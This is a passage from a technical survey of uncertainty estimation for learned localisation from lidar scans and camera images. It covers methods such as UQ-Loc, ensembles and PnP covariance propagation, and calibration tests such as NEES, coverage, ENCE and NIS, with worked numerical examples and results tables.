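Joint training had mixed effects on pose accuracy. On two routes in Oxford, with two training drives each, estimating a separate uncertainty for each image lowered the average median error from 3.32 m to 2.91 m but raised the mean error from 8.03 m to 9.56 m, as would be expected if training neglects difficult images. On a road in Shanghai, both errors fell. The best result was a median error of 0.29 m on a 1.9 km loop in Paris, after training on 148,000 images. This is still far from meeting the requirement for local streets that 95% of errors be below 0.10 m.

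### UQ-Loc: uncertainty for scene coordinates

*UQ-Loc* (Komorowski, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to LightLoc, a scene-coordinate system for laser scans. LightLoc divides each scan into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts where each one lies in the map. UQ-Loc also outputs a three-by-three covariance for each voxel, in Cholesky form. Training uses the likelihood loss plus a term that keeps the covariances of neighbouring voxels similar.

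UQ-Loc then uses the covariances to help find the pose. LightLoc counts a voxel as agreeing with a trial pose if its predicted and transformed positions are within a fixed distance of each other. UQ-Loc instead requires the squared Mahalanobis distance between them to be below 4. If the covariances are correct, about 74% of valid matches pass this test at the true pose. A voxel on a glass wall may have a larger position error than a voxel on a brick wall and still count.

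On recordings from Oxford, the share of poses within 0.5 m and 1° of the truth rose from 26.5% with LightLoc's published network to 49.5% with UQ-Loc. Komorowski also changed one component at a time:

| Training loss | Test for agreement | Mean error | Median error | Within 0.5 m and 1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Fixed distance | 0.63 m | 0.46 m | 42.8% |
| Likelihood | Fixed distance | 0.81 m | 0.49 m | 40.4% |
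| Likelihood | Mahalanobis | 0.76 m | 0.46 m | 48.0% |
| Likelihood with smoothing | Mahalanobis | 0.68 m | 0.45 m | 49.5% |

The version without uncertainty already reached 42.8%, so most of the gain over the published network came from something else in the training. This version also had the lowest mean error in the table. The full system has a higher mean error but a slightly lower median and more poses within 0.5 m, so its larger errors must have grown. Komorowski suggests the opposite, that likelihood training reduces the largest errors and slightly increases typical ones.

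UQ-Loc's stated voxel errors were well calibrated. The gap between stated and observed coverage, averaged over confidence levels from 5% to 95%, was 1.4 percentage points in Oxford and 1.0 on a university campus in Michigan. This test covers only the voxel positions, and UQ-Loc does not output a covariance for the vehicle's pose.

### Dropout and ensembles

The likelihood loss does not capture epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are meant to detect it by comparing several networks that fit the training data about equally well.

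Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, which limits overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network is in use. It runs the same image through the network many times, with different parts switched off, and takes the mean of the results as the estimate and their variance as the uncertainty. An ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting values. Both methods need multiple runs per image, but an ensemble also requires training and storing multiple networks.

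If each of *M* networks also outputs its own variance, the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

An ensemble's error estimate combines the average noise that its networks predict with their disagreement about the position. Networks that output only a position provide only the disagreement. With a blurred image, five such networks might disagree by only 0.05 m while blur causes errors of 0.10 m in all of them. Disagreement alone would then understate the total error of 0.11 m by more than half.

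Vaghi, Ballardini and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware DNN for Multi-Modal Camera Localization*, compared the methods on one localiser, which takes a camera image and a rough pose, renders the lidar map as seen from that pose, and estimates the correction to the pose. The rough pose was off by up to 2 m and 10° on each axis. Dropout used 30 runs per image, and the ensemble had five networks.

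They also tested evidential regression, which needs only one run of the network. For each pose component, the network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances, and a formula turns these into an uncertainty estimate. The network was harder to train with this method. The original loss worked poorly, so they replaced it and had to reduce the weight of the new loss partway through training.

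The poses with the largest predicted variances were discarded to test whether the uncertainty identified bad poses. The results below are for one drive from KITTI, a public dataset recorded from a car in Germany.

| Method | Mean error, all poses | Share discarded | Mean error, remaining poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.65 m | none | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 m | 27.2% | 0.68 m |
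| Ensemble | 0.57 m | 24.7% | 0.50 m |
| Evidential regression | 0.65 m | 22.0% | 0.58 m |

Discarding more than a quarter of the dropout poses hardly reduced the error, so the stated variance did little to separate good poses from bad ones. Yet dropout seemed better calibrated than the ensemble in horizontal position. The gap between stated and observed coverage averaged 4.5 and 6.6 percentage points on the two axes for dropout, against 7.7 and 9.3 for the ensemble. Coverage over a whole drive can look reasonable even when the individual values are uninformative, as with the car that reports the same error in clear weather and snow.

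Zangeneh and colleagues found a similar weakness in direct pose regression. They ranked test images by estimated uncertainty and again by actual error, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Dropout inside the network averaged 0.12 over 18 scenes, even with 100 runs per image. Dropping random pixels from the image instead gave 0.31 for position and 0.37 for rotation. Their method, which estimates how well an image and its predicted pose fit the training data, reached 0.45 for position and 0.35 for rotation.

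Neither dropout nor an ensemble can reveal an error that all the networks share. If the positions in the training data are 0.20 m too far north, every network learns the same offset, so their predictions agree even though they are wrong.

### Learning the covariance from repeated measurements

Repeating a measurement at a known pose provides a measured covariance, which ordinary training data lacks. The network can then learn to predict that covariance directly.

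In *On Uncertainty Quantification for Convolutional Neural Network LiDAR Localization*, Joerger and Wang of Virginia Tech, with Ali Hassani, drove a small rover for 100 laps of a figure-eight laboratory track while infrared cameras recorded its true pose. They used 30 laps for training and 70 for validation. The network first learned to estimate position and heading from laser scans. They then calculated the covariance of its errors at each point on the track over repeated laps and trained a second branch to output that covariance in Cholesky form. The network uses 5% dropout only to reduce overfitting, and it outputs the covariance in a single run.

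The predicted covariances roughly matched the measured ones, apart from a small shift in time. Both were larger along the track than across it. The test covered only places where the network had already learned the error, in a room where nothing else moved. Even there, the errors depended on more than location, since removing the laps recorded while the laser scanner was warming up reduced their spread by a factor of three.

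For scan matching, a computer can generate the repetitions. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization*, used iterative closest point (ICP), a common algorithm that starts from a guessed pose and improves the alignment step by step. They proceeded as follows:

1. They built a local map from the scans recorded just before and after the chosen one.
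2. They moved the true pose by a random amount, with standard deviations of 1 m and 5° on each axis, and ran ICP from there.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated the covariance of the final errors around the true pose.
4. They trained a network to predict that covariance from the scan, again in Cholesky form.

Only the starting guess varies between the 1,000 runs. The covariance therefore depends on how wrong the guesses are assumed to be, and a car with better odometry could have much smaller matching errors. The map also comes from the same drive as the scan, recorded within seconds of it, so a parked lorry appears in both, whereas a real map may be months old.

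On one KITTI drive, ICP alone had an average error of 5.6 cm. A Kalman filter reduced this to 3.0 cm when it used a fixed covariance and to 2.1 cm when it used the predicted covariances. But the training and test scans were selected at random from the same drives, so a test scan could come from almost the same place as a training scan.

A later version, *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, keeps the training and test parts of each drive separate and predicts covariances without a map. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it on ten drives, again against a filter with a fixed covariance. The change in average position error ranged from a 0.19% increase to a 10.6% reduction, and in seven drives the improvement was below 1.2%. The fixed value was the average of the predicted covariances for the same drive, so the comparison measures only the benefit of varying the covariance from scan to scan. The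 predicted covariances tended to include no correlation between forward and sideways errors.

### From keypoint errors to a pose covariance

In a keypoint system, the network can output a two-by-two covariance in pixels for each point, learned either through the likelihood loss or by an uncertainty branch added later. The system must then convert this pixel uncertainty into uncertainty in metres and degrees.

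Let keypoint *k* have a known position $X_k$ in the world and an observed position $u_k$ in the image, with covariance $\Sigma_k$. For a trial pose θ, the camera should see the point at π(θ, $X_k$). PnP looks for the pose that minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_k r_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}r_k,\qquad r_k=u_k-\pi(\theta,X_k)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to uncertain points. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses this weighting to locate an aircraft from the corners of a runway.

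The covariance of the result follows from a linear approximation around the solution. A small pose change δ moves keypoint *k* in the image by about $J_k\delta$, where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image position with respect to the pose. If the pixel errors are $\varepsilon_k$, the pose that minimises the sum shifts by

$$\delta=H^{-1}\sum_k J_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}\varepsilon_k,\qquad H=\sum_k J_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}J_k$$

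For independent keypoint errors, the covariance of the sum is *H* itself. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ on both sides gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\delta)=H^{-1}HH^{-1}=H^{-1}$$

A keypoint contributes more to *H* if its image position is precise and shifts a lot when the pose changes. *Linear-Covariance Loss for End-to-End Learning of 6D Pose Estimation* (2023) linearises PnP more generally, using the implicit function theorem, which describes how the minimum of a function moves when its inputs change.

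For example, suppose a car faces two corners of a building that are 10 m apart and 50 m ahead, level with the camera and placed symmetrically about its line of sight. The focal length is 1,000 pixels, each keypoint has an independent error of 1 pixel, and the car's orientation is known. Let *Z* be the distance to the building, *a* half the distance between the corners, *f* the focal length and σ the pixel error. If the car moves sideways by 1 m, both points shift by *f*/*Z* = 20 pixels in the same direction. If it moves forward by 1 m, they move apart, each by only *fa*/*Z*² = 2 pixels. The formula gives

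$$\sigma_{\text{lateral}}=\frac{\sigma Z}{\sqrt2\,f}=0.035\ \text{m},\qquad \sigma_{\text{depth}}=\frac{\sigma Z^2}{\sqrt2\,fa}=0.35\ \text{m}$$

The depth is ten times less certain than the lateral position, and the ratio is always *Z*/*a*. For an aircraft 1,000 m from the end of a runway 45 m wide, the ratio would be 44. On a local street, where the required standard deviation is 0.05 m in both directions, the car would meet the lateral requirement, but its longitudinal standard deviation would be seven times too large. Meeting the longitudinal requirement by averaging would take about 50 such pairs of corners. A keypoint to the side of the car would help more, because forward movement shifts it much further across the image.

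*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes a version that takes the orientation from the aircraft's inertial system and solves only for position, which works with as few as two keypoints. In the car example, a heading error of 0.1° shifts the estimated lateral position by 0.087 m, more than twice the 0.035 m error from the keypoints, so a covariance that treats the heading as exact would be badly overconfident.

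The error estimate also needs to include errors in the map. *Uncertainty-Aware Camera Pose Estimation from Points and Lines* (2021) converts the uncertainty of each three-dimensional point to pixels and adds it to the uncertainty of the point's image position. The same map error covers more pixels when the point is closer to the camera, so an error of 0.10 m amounts to 2 pixels at 50 m and 10 pixels at 10 m. Since the distance depends on the pose that PnP has yet to find, the method uses either an average distance for the scene or a rough initial pose.

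The linear formula is accurate only if the image positions change almost in proportion to the pose over the whole range of likely errors. In the example, the corners are 200 pixels apart in the image, and the distance to the building is 10,000 m divided by this pixel separation. With keypoint errors of 20 pixels instead of 1, the formula gives a depth of 50 m with a standard deviation of 7.1 m, so the two-standard-deviation range is 36 m to 64 m. The exact relation gives 39 m to 70 m for the corresponding pixel separations. The true distribution has a long tail on the far side, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce because it is symmetrical. *SteinPnP* (2026) therefore estimates the pose distribution without assuming a particular shape.

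Other failures do not depend on the size of the noise. Keypoints that are close together or badly arranged may barely constrain some movements, so *H* is nearly impossible to invert. The formula also describes uncertainty only near one solution. If PnP has matched the wrong corners, or if a second pose explains the image equally well, the covariance can be tiny while the pose is metres from the truth.

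The assumption that keypoint errors are independent is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Glare or blur can push many keypoints in the same direction, and averaging does not remove such an error. The average shift of 20 keypoints has a standard deviation 22% of a single keypoint's if their errors are independent, but 72% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Calibrated error estimates for individual points, such as the voxels in UQ-Loc, therefore do not guarantee calibrated pose uncertainty.

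## Measuring whether the stated errors are right

Calibration tests compare a localiser's stated errors with its actual errors at positions where a more accurate instrument has recorded a reference pose. Each position gives an error vector *d*, the difference between the estimated and reference poses, and a stated covariance Σ. Every test combines many such pairs, and each way of combining them can hide some miscalibration.

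### Normalised estimation error squared

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\varepsilon=d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$$

If the errors average to zero and the covariance is correct, the expected NEES equals *n*, the number of quantities in the pose:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]\right)=\operatorname{tr}(I)=n$$

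The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) should average *n*, the number of estimated dimensions, which is 3 for two coordinates and a heading, and 6 for a full pose. If the errors are also Gaussian, the NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. Some papers divide it by *n*, so that the ideal average is 1.

Suppose the NEES of a car's three-number pose averages 4.5 instead of 3. If the stated variances are too small by the same factor in every direction, the true variances are 1.5 times the stated ones, and the true standard deviations are √1.5 = 1.22 times the stated ones. The nominal 95% region contains every error with a NEES below 7.81. With the correct covariance, that limit becomes 7.81/1.5 = 5.21, so the region contains only 84% of errors.

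Other faults can produce the same average:

| Cause of a mean NEES of 4.5 | Coverage of the nominal 95% region |
|---|---|
| All standard deviations too small by a factor of 1.22 | 84% |
| Correct covariance, but a constant offset of 1.22 standard deviations | 85% |
| 98% of errors as stated, 2% with standard deviations 5.1 times larger | 93% |

A larger covariance is the right remedy when the stated covariance is too small, but not when the estimates have an offset. *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for an offset separately, by dividing each error by its stated uncertainty and checking whether the results are distributed symmetrically around zero. In simulations, the full procedure identified the right fault 80% to 100% of the time. On real radio-positioning data, it found both an offset and an overly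 large covariance while the receiver stood still. An offset raises the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) and an overly large covariance lowers it, so the average can look acceptable when both are present.

The mean NEES also varies by chance. For 100 independent three-number poses from a calibrated localiser, it falls between 2.54 and 3.50 in 95% of tests. *ModTrack* (2026), which describes a system for tracking people with several cameras, labels covariances overconfident if the mean is above such an interval and conservative if it is below. But successive positions on a drive are rarely independent. If an error persists for ten seconds, 100 positions recorded in that time amount to roughly one independent sample. Their mean then varies about as much as a single NEES value, which falls between 0.22 and 9.35 in 95% of cases, so a mean of 4.5 would be consistent with a calibrated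 localiser.

### Coverage curves

A coverage test counts how often the truth lies inside the stated region. At a nominal level α, the observed coverage over *N* positions is

$$\hat C(\alpha)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\!\left[\varepsilon_i\le\chi^2_{n,\alpha}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The limit $\chi^2_{n,\alpha}$ comes from the chi-squared distribution. For α = 95%, it is 3.84 for one quantity, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. A coverage curve plots $\hat C(\alpha)$ against α. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

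The average coverage error is the mean vertical distance from the diagonal over *m* levels:

$$\text{ACE}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\left|\hat C(\alpha_j)-\alpha_j\right|$$

The gap of 1.4 percentage points for UQ-Loc's voxels in Oxford is an average of this kind. Komorowski also plotted the curve, which showed slight overconfidence. The average alone cannot show overconfidence because it discards the sign.

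The gap between nominal and actual coverage is a poor measure of calibration for rare errors. If a nominal 99.9% region covers 99% of cases, the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, but errors outside the region are ten times as frequent as stated.

Coverage and NEES can give different results. *FoundationCov* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) added covariances to three existing networks that estimate camera poses and depth from sets of images. On new datasets, the coverage error averaged about 9 percentage points. For one network's depth estimates, the NEES divided by *n* was 0.54 on two datasets, but the coverage error was 4 points on one and 14 on the other. Part of this difference may arise because the NEES figure is a median over short image sequences, while the coverage curve averages over the whole dataset.

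### Stated and observed error by bin

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) measures whether large stated errors go with large actual ones. The tester sorts the positions by stated uncertainty, divides them into *B* bins and, in each bin, compares the root-mean-square stated standard deviation $s_b$ with the root-mean-square error $r_b$.

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\frac{|r_b-s_b|}{s_b}$$

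For example, a localiser states an error of 0.05 m for half of its positions, where the real error is 0.10 m, and 0.30 m for the other half, where the real error is 0.27 m. Over all positions, the root-mean-square stated error is 0.22 m and the real one is 0.20 m, so the localiser looks slightly cautious. The ENCE is (100% + 10%)/2 = 55%, mainly because the real error is twice the stated error in the first half, where the car would trust its position most.

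Even a perfectly calibrated localiser has an expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) above zero, because of random variation within the bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, showed that this score grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 5,000 perfectly calibrated values in 36 bins, it is about 5%. Scores for two localisers are therefore comparable only with the same binning and a similar amount of data. Pernot suggests computing the ENCE for several numbers of bins and extrapolating to zero bins. For a chemistry dataset with a published ENCE of about 5%, this gave an estimated calibration error of about 2%.

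A localiser that always states the same correct average error also passes, because sorting by a constant creates arbitrary bins.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares the whole distribution of errors with the assumed one. The tester sorts the NEES values and plots them against the values expected from the chi-squared distribution. If the errors are Gaussian and calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. If every stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.22, the points follow a straight line with a slope of 1.5. If only the largest errors are more frequent than assumed, the line bends upwards at the end.

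For 1,000 poses of three numbers each, the largest NEES should be around 16. A value of 60 would suggest a heavy tail or a wrong match, even if coverage at 95% looked right. However, the end of the plot depends on only a few errors, and mixing easy and difficult conditions can bend it in the same way.

### Likelihood and sharpness

The negative log-likelihood, the loss used in training, is also a common test score. It is useful for comparing different covariances for the same position estimates, but it combines accuracy and calibration in one number. Suppose localiser A has a root-mean-square error of 0.10 m and reports a standard deviation of 0.05 m, while localiser B has an error of 0.30 m and reports 0.30 m. Without the constant term, A scores −1.00 and B scores −0.70. Lower is better, so A ranks higher, even though its nominal 95% range covers only 67% of errors and B is perfectly calibrated.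 The score also depends on units, and changing metres to centimetres adds 4.6 per coordinate.

Sharpness needs its own measure, usually the width of the stated range or the area of the stated ellipse. In two dimensions, the area of the 95% ellipse is

$$A=5.99\,\pi\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$$

*Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (Yin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes this area alongside coverage in a benchmark for aircraft that match images to a terrain model. But the area does not depend on which direction is more uncertain. Standard deviations of 0.10 m across the lane and 0.30 m along it give the same 0.56 m² as 0.30 m across and 0.10 m along, which would be far worse for staying in the lane.

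Some scores combine coverage and width, such as the coverage width-based criterion, which multiplies the average width by a penalty if coverage is below its target. With the constant originally proposed, the score more than doubles as soon as coverage drops below 95% and rises thirteenfold at 90%. With 1,000 independent positions, chance can move the measured coverage of a correct 95% range by up to about 1.4 points either way, so nearly half of correct localisers would fall below 95% and have their scores more than doubled.

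Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* and found that the metrics often gave conflicting results. They warn that researchers could pick whichever metric makes their method look best. They found the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion the most dependable, despite the weaknesses described above.

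*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* clearly shows such a conflict. It reports tests of error estimates for keypoints on people in photographs, before and after corrections that left the keypoints unchanged. The ranking score measures how well the stated uncertainty separates accurate keypoints from inaccurate ones, and 1 is the best score.

| Stated distribution | Average coverage error | ENCE | Ranking score |
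|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.5 points | 15.4% | 0.948 |
| Rescaled Gaussian | 6.0 points | 8.1% | 0.948 |
| Rescaled, with heavier tails | 0.2 points | 7.7% | 0.948 |

Rescaling the Gaussian brought the stated variances closer to the variances of the actual errors but made coverage worse, because the errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

### Why correlation is not calibration

The ranking score in the table stayed the same while calibration changed, and the same can happen with any measure of correlation. If a localiser halves all its stated standard deviations, their order and their correlation with the actual errors do not change, but the coverage of a nominal 95% range for one coordinate falls from 95% to 67%. A high correlation helps a system discard its worst position estimates, but a car also needs standard deviations of the right size to calculate how many metres to keep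 from the kerb.

A low correlation does not prove poor calibration either. Suppose a localiser outputs a standard deviation of 0.05 m for half its positions and 0.15 m for the rest, and both values are correct. Many errors in the second group are still small by chance, so the correlation between the standard deviation and the size of the error is only 0.51. The rank agreement of 0.45 that Zangeneh and colleagues found for their pose regressor may therefore be closer to the highest achievable value than it looks.

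### Good averages and poor conditions

Average calibration means that stated errors are right over a whole test set. Conditional calibration means that they are also right within each group of cases, such as night driving. A vehicle needs conditional calibration because it faces one set of conditions at a time. The car that states the same error in clear weather and snow has only average calibration. Good averages can also hide faults in one place or on one axis. If a junction accounts for 1% of the positions and the stated 95% region never contains the truth there, coverage of 96% elsewhere still gives 95% overall. Similarly, if the lateral variance is 1.6 times the stated value and the longitudinal variance is 0.4 times, the NEES over both axes still averages the correct value of 2. The joint 95% region covers about 94%, but a 95% range for the lateral error covers only 88%.

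A directional test reveals the last fault. Yin and colleagues divide the squared error along a chosen direction *v* by the variance stated for that direction:

$$\frac{(v^\top d)^2}{v^\top\Sigma v}$$

This should average 1 in the lateral and longitudinal directions separately. The tester must choose the directions beforehand, because someone who tried many would eventually find a bad one by chance.

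Wu and Campbell plotted the normalised squared errors of their car's place-recognition system separately for sunny, night and snowy drives. Neither a constant covariance nor an earlier baseline captured the long tail of errors at night and in snow.

*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) measured the same problem in pedestrian positions from several cameras. In simulated bad weather and with degraded images, one method's nominal 86.5% region covered 85.9% of errors, but its NEES divided by *n* was 2.7, so some errors must have been far larger than stated. Another method used one correction factor throughout. In the fifth of detections where the detector was least confident, its two-number NEES averaged 31 instead of 2, so its standard deviations were almost four times too small. A separate factor for each condition helped, but the stated errors were still too small for low-confidence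 detections and too large for high-confidence ones.

*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that the ENCE formula works with any bins. Grouping positions by time of day or road section, instead of by stated uncertainty, tests conditional calibration. For road tunnels, Saad Saoud and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty by conditions such as lane, speed, traffic density, camera visibility and tunnel segment. Each split leaves fewer positions per group, so testers need to choose the groups that matter most before they collect the data.

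### Checking without ground truth

The NEES requires the true position, which a vehicle does not have in normal operation. With a Kalman filter, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) can be used instead. The innovation ν is the difference between a new measurement and the filter's prediction of it. The filter also computes a covariance *S* for this difference, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement.

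$$\text{NIS}=\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$$

The expected value of the normalised innovation squared is the number of quantities measured, so it is 2 for a localiser that supplies two coordinates, even if the filter also tracks speed and heading. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average by this number and interprets a result above 1 as overconfidence or a significant offset, and one below 1 as underconfidence. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes an average over a window of recent measurements for use during operation.

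The NIS measures only how well measurements agree with predictions, so it can miss an error that affects both. Suppose a localiser's map is shifted by 0.20 m and the filter has no other source of absolute position. The filter's estimate settles 0.20 m from the truth, and new measurements agree with it. For one coordinate, the NIS averages 1, as it would without the shift. If the filter's stated standard deviation is 0.05 m, the NEES averages 1 + (0.20/0.05)² = 17 instead of 1.

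The NIS can also be correct when both parts of *S* are wrong, because a measurement covariance that is too large can compensate for a prediction covariance that is too small.

### Errors in the reference position

The "truth" in these tests is itself a measurement. Yin and colleagues write the observed difference as *d* = *e* − *u*, where *e* is the localiser's error and *u* the reference's. If the two errors are independent, the covariance of *d* is the sum of their covariances. For example, if a localiser with a correctly stated standard deviation of 0.05 m is tested against a reference with 0.03 m, the observed differences have a standard deviation of 0.058 m. The localiser's one-coordinate NEES then averages 1.36 instead of 1, and its 95% range covers only 91% of the reference values, so a calibrated system looks overconfident. Replacing Σ with the sum of both covariances removes the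 effect, but only if the reference's own stated error is right.

Shared errors are more dangerous because they make a localiser look better than it is. If the localiser and the reference use the same map, an offset in the map cancels out of *d*. *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone* (Daum, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way that a reference stops being independent of the system it is used to test. Outdoor reference instruments often measure position but not orientation, so researchers fill in the orientation from an inertial sensor that the tested system also uses.

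Time alignment matters as much as the quality of the instrument. If the two clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s appears to have a longitudinal error of 0.30 m. If the stated standard deviation is 0.10 m, this error alone adds 9 to the NEES. The false error points along the direction of travel and grows with speed, which helps identify it. *Galilean Robots, Aristotelian Sensors* (2026) reports that, in experiments with radio and inertial sensors, correcting the clock offset of the reference cameras generally lowered the measured error.

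Daum and colleagues estimate the clock offset from the bends in the two recorded paths. All points on a rigid vehicle turn at the same moment, so the time shift that best lines up the bends is the offset. The method needs neither orientation nor a common coordinate system, but it cannot work on a straight road.

Spatial alignment can also hide errors. Many evaluation tools first shift and rotate the estimated path to fit the reference as closely as possible, which removes any constant offset. A moving vehicle could not make this correction itself, so calibration tests should use fixed, independently measured coordinates. The tester must also know the distance between the localiser's sensor and the reference sensor on the vehicle, because the two follow different paths in a turn.

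### Tests for planners, filters and certification

For a planner that keeps a car within its lane, the most important measure is lateral coverage at the probability the planner uses, calculated separately for each driving condition. Sharpness is the next most important. An average over all confidence levels is of little use here, because good coverage at 50% cannot make up for poor coverage at 99%.

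For a filter, the relative size and direction of the covariances matter most, because they determine how much weight each measurement gets. The NEES and the directional test suit this purpose, and the NIS can serve as a check during operation. Yin and colleagues also test the effect on a position update directly. They combine a prior position of known uncertainty with the localiser's measurement and calculate the expected squared error of the result.

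Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 m. The table shows the root-mean-square error after the update:

| Localiser's real error | Stated error | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.20 m | 1 m | 0.51 m |
| 2 m | 0.20 m | 1.9 m |

In the last case, ignoring the localiser would have been better. During development, Yin and colleagues found a covariance model that had a better likelihood than a constant covariance but gave worse updates, sometimes because it gave less weight to accurate positions. Their final method lowered the expected squared error after an update by 7.7% on one test set and 5.5% on another. They did not test it in continuous flight, where errors that persist from one image to the next would do more harm than scattered ones.

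A certification case depends on rare errors, which have little effect on average scores. The freeway requirement for self-driving cars concerns errors beyond 5.73 standard deviations, while a coverage curve usually stops at 95% or 99%. The relevant evidence is how many errors exceed the protection level in each condition, measured against an independent reference. A quantile plot helps by showing where the observed errors deviate from the assumed distribution and how far into the tail the data extend.

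## Correcting stated errors after training

A learned localiser's stated errors are often too small on new data because the network learned them partly from its own training errors. Retraining the whole network might help, but it could also change the position estimates. It takes less computation to keep the network unchanged and correct its stated errors using held-out data, meaning images or scans with known poses that were not used in training.

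### Scaling every covariance by one factor

The simplest correction multiplies every covariance by the same number:

$$\tilde\Sigma_i=\tau^2\Sigma_i$$

The factor comes from the likelihood loss on the held-out data. If the errors have *n* dimensions and their mean NEES is $\bar\varepsilon$, the average loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(\tau)=n\log\tau+\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{2\tau^2}$$

which is lowest at $\tau^2=\bar\varepsilon/n$. A car whose three-number pose has a mean NEES of 4.5 instead of 3 should therefore multiply its variances by 1.5. Thousands of errors determine a single number, so there is little risk of overfitting.

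Multiplying every covariance by the same factor cannot change which estimates look most uncertain, or the direction in which each one is uncertain. If the lateral variances are too small and the longitudinal ones too large, the mean normalised estimation error squared (NEES) can still equal its expected value, and the correction then changes nothing.

The mean also gives a lot of weight to a few large errors. If the car's mean of 4.5 comes from 2% of errors having standard deviations 5.1 times larger than stated, scaling raises the coverage of the nominal 95% region from 93% to 97%. But the region still contains only 7% of those errors and is now wider than necessary for all the others.

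### Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution

The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has heavier tails. A number ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy they are, and the distribution becomes Gaussian as ν grows. It is equivalent to a Gaussian whose variance changes at random from case to case, as might happen when some keypoints are clearly visible and others are partly hidden. For a two-dimensional error *r*, such as a keypoint's error in pixels,

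$$P\left(r^\top S^{-1}r>x\right)=\left(1+\frac{x}{\nu}\right)^{-\nu/2}$$

where the scale matrix *S* sets the size and shape of the distribution. The covariance is $\frac{\nu}{\nu-2}S$, provided ν is greater than 2. To correct a trained network, *S* is set to $\tau^2\Sigma$, and the held-out data determine both τ and ν.

The choice between a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution matters most for rare errors. In two dimensions, the region containing 99.9% of errors extends 6.0 standard deviations from the centre for a Student-t with six degrees of freedom, compared with 3.7 for a Gaussian with the same covariance.

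Heavy tails also explain why scaling a Gaussian can improve its variances and worsen its average coverage. Suppose the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 6, and a network describes them with Gaussians whose variances are 25% too small. The real standard deviation is then 15% larger than the stated one. Scaling corrects the variances exactly, with this effect on coverage:

| Nominal coverage | Before scaling | After scaling |
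|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 76% | 83% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |
| 99% | 95% | 97% |

Scaling the variances raised the average coverage error from 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points. A few large errors account for much of the variance, so a Gaussian with the correct variance is too wide for typical errors. The smaller, unscaled variances happened to fit the middle of the distribution. Scaling improved coverage at the 90% level and above, where a vehicle needs accurate regions, but these levels make up only a small part of the average.

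### The Airbus keypoint study

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, an Airbus-led study from July 2026, applied both corrections to YOLO-Pose, a family of fast networks that find objects and their keypoints in one run. The researchers froze the trained networks and added small output branches (heads) that predict a two-by-two covariance for each keypoint in Cholesky form. The keypoints stay the same, so an operator who has validated or certified them may not need to do so again. The heads add 4–16% to the computation.

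The heads learn from the frozen network's errors on its training images, using the likelihood loss. During training, the network proposes many candidates that it would discard in normal use, and large objects can dominate the loss. The study therefore weights each candidate by

$$w=\frac{c^{\alpha}}{A}$$

where *c* is the network's confidence in the detection, *A* is the object's area in the image and α sets the strength of the confidence term. Dividing by the area matters for landing, because a distant runway covers few pixels. Without either weight, the coverage error of the large YOLO-NAS-Pose model after Gaussian scaling was 8.0 percentage points instead of 6.0.

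The main tests used COCO, a public collection of photographs, with keypoints on people's bodies. A fifth of the validation images served for calibration and the rest for testing. The study fitted a separate scale factor for each type of keypoint, such as a knee or an ankle, and for the Student-t version also a separate ν. Each entry gives the average coverage error in percentage points, followed by the ENCE:

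| Model | Uncorrected | Scaled Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-NAS-Pose, large | 2.5 / 15.4% | 6.0 / 8.1% | 0.2 / 7.7% |
| YOLO26-Pose, small | 4.7 / 5.3% | 5.5 / 4.3% | 0.6 / 3.0% |
| YOLO26-Pose, large | 5.4 / 7.1% | 6.6 / 6.1% | 0.4 / 7.4% |

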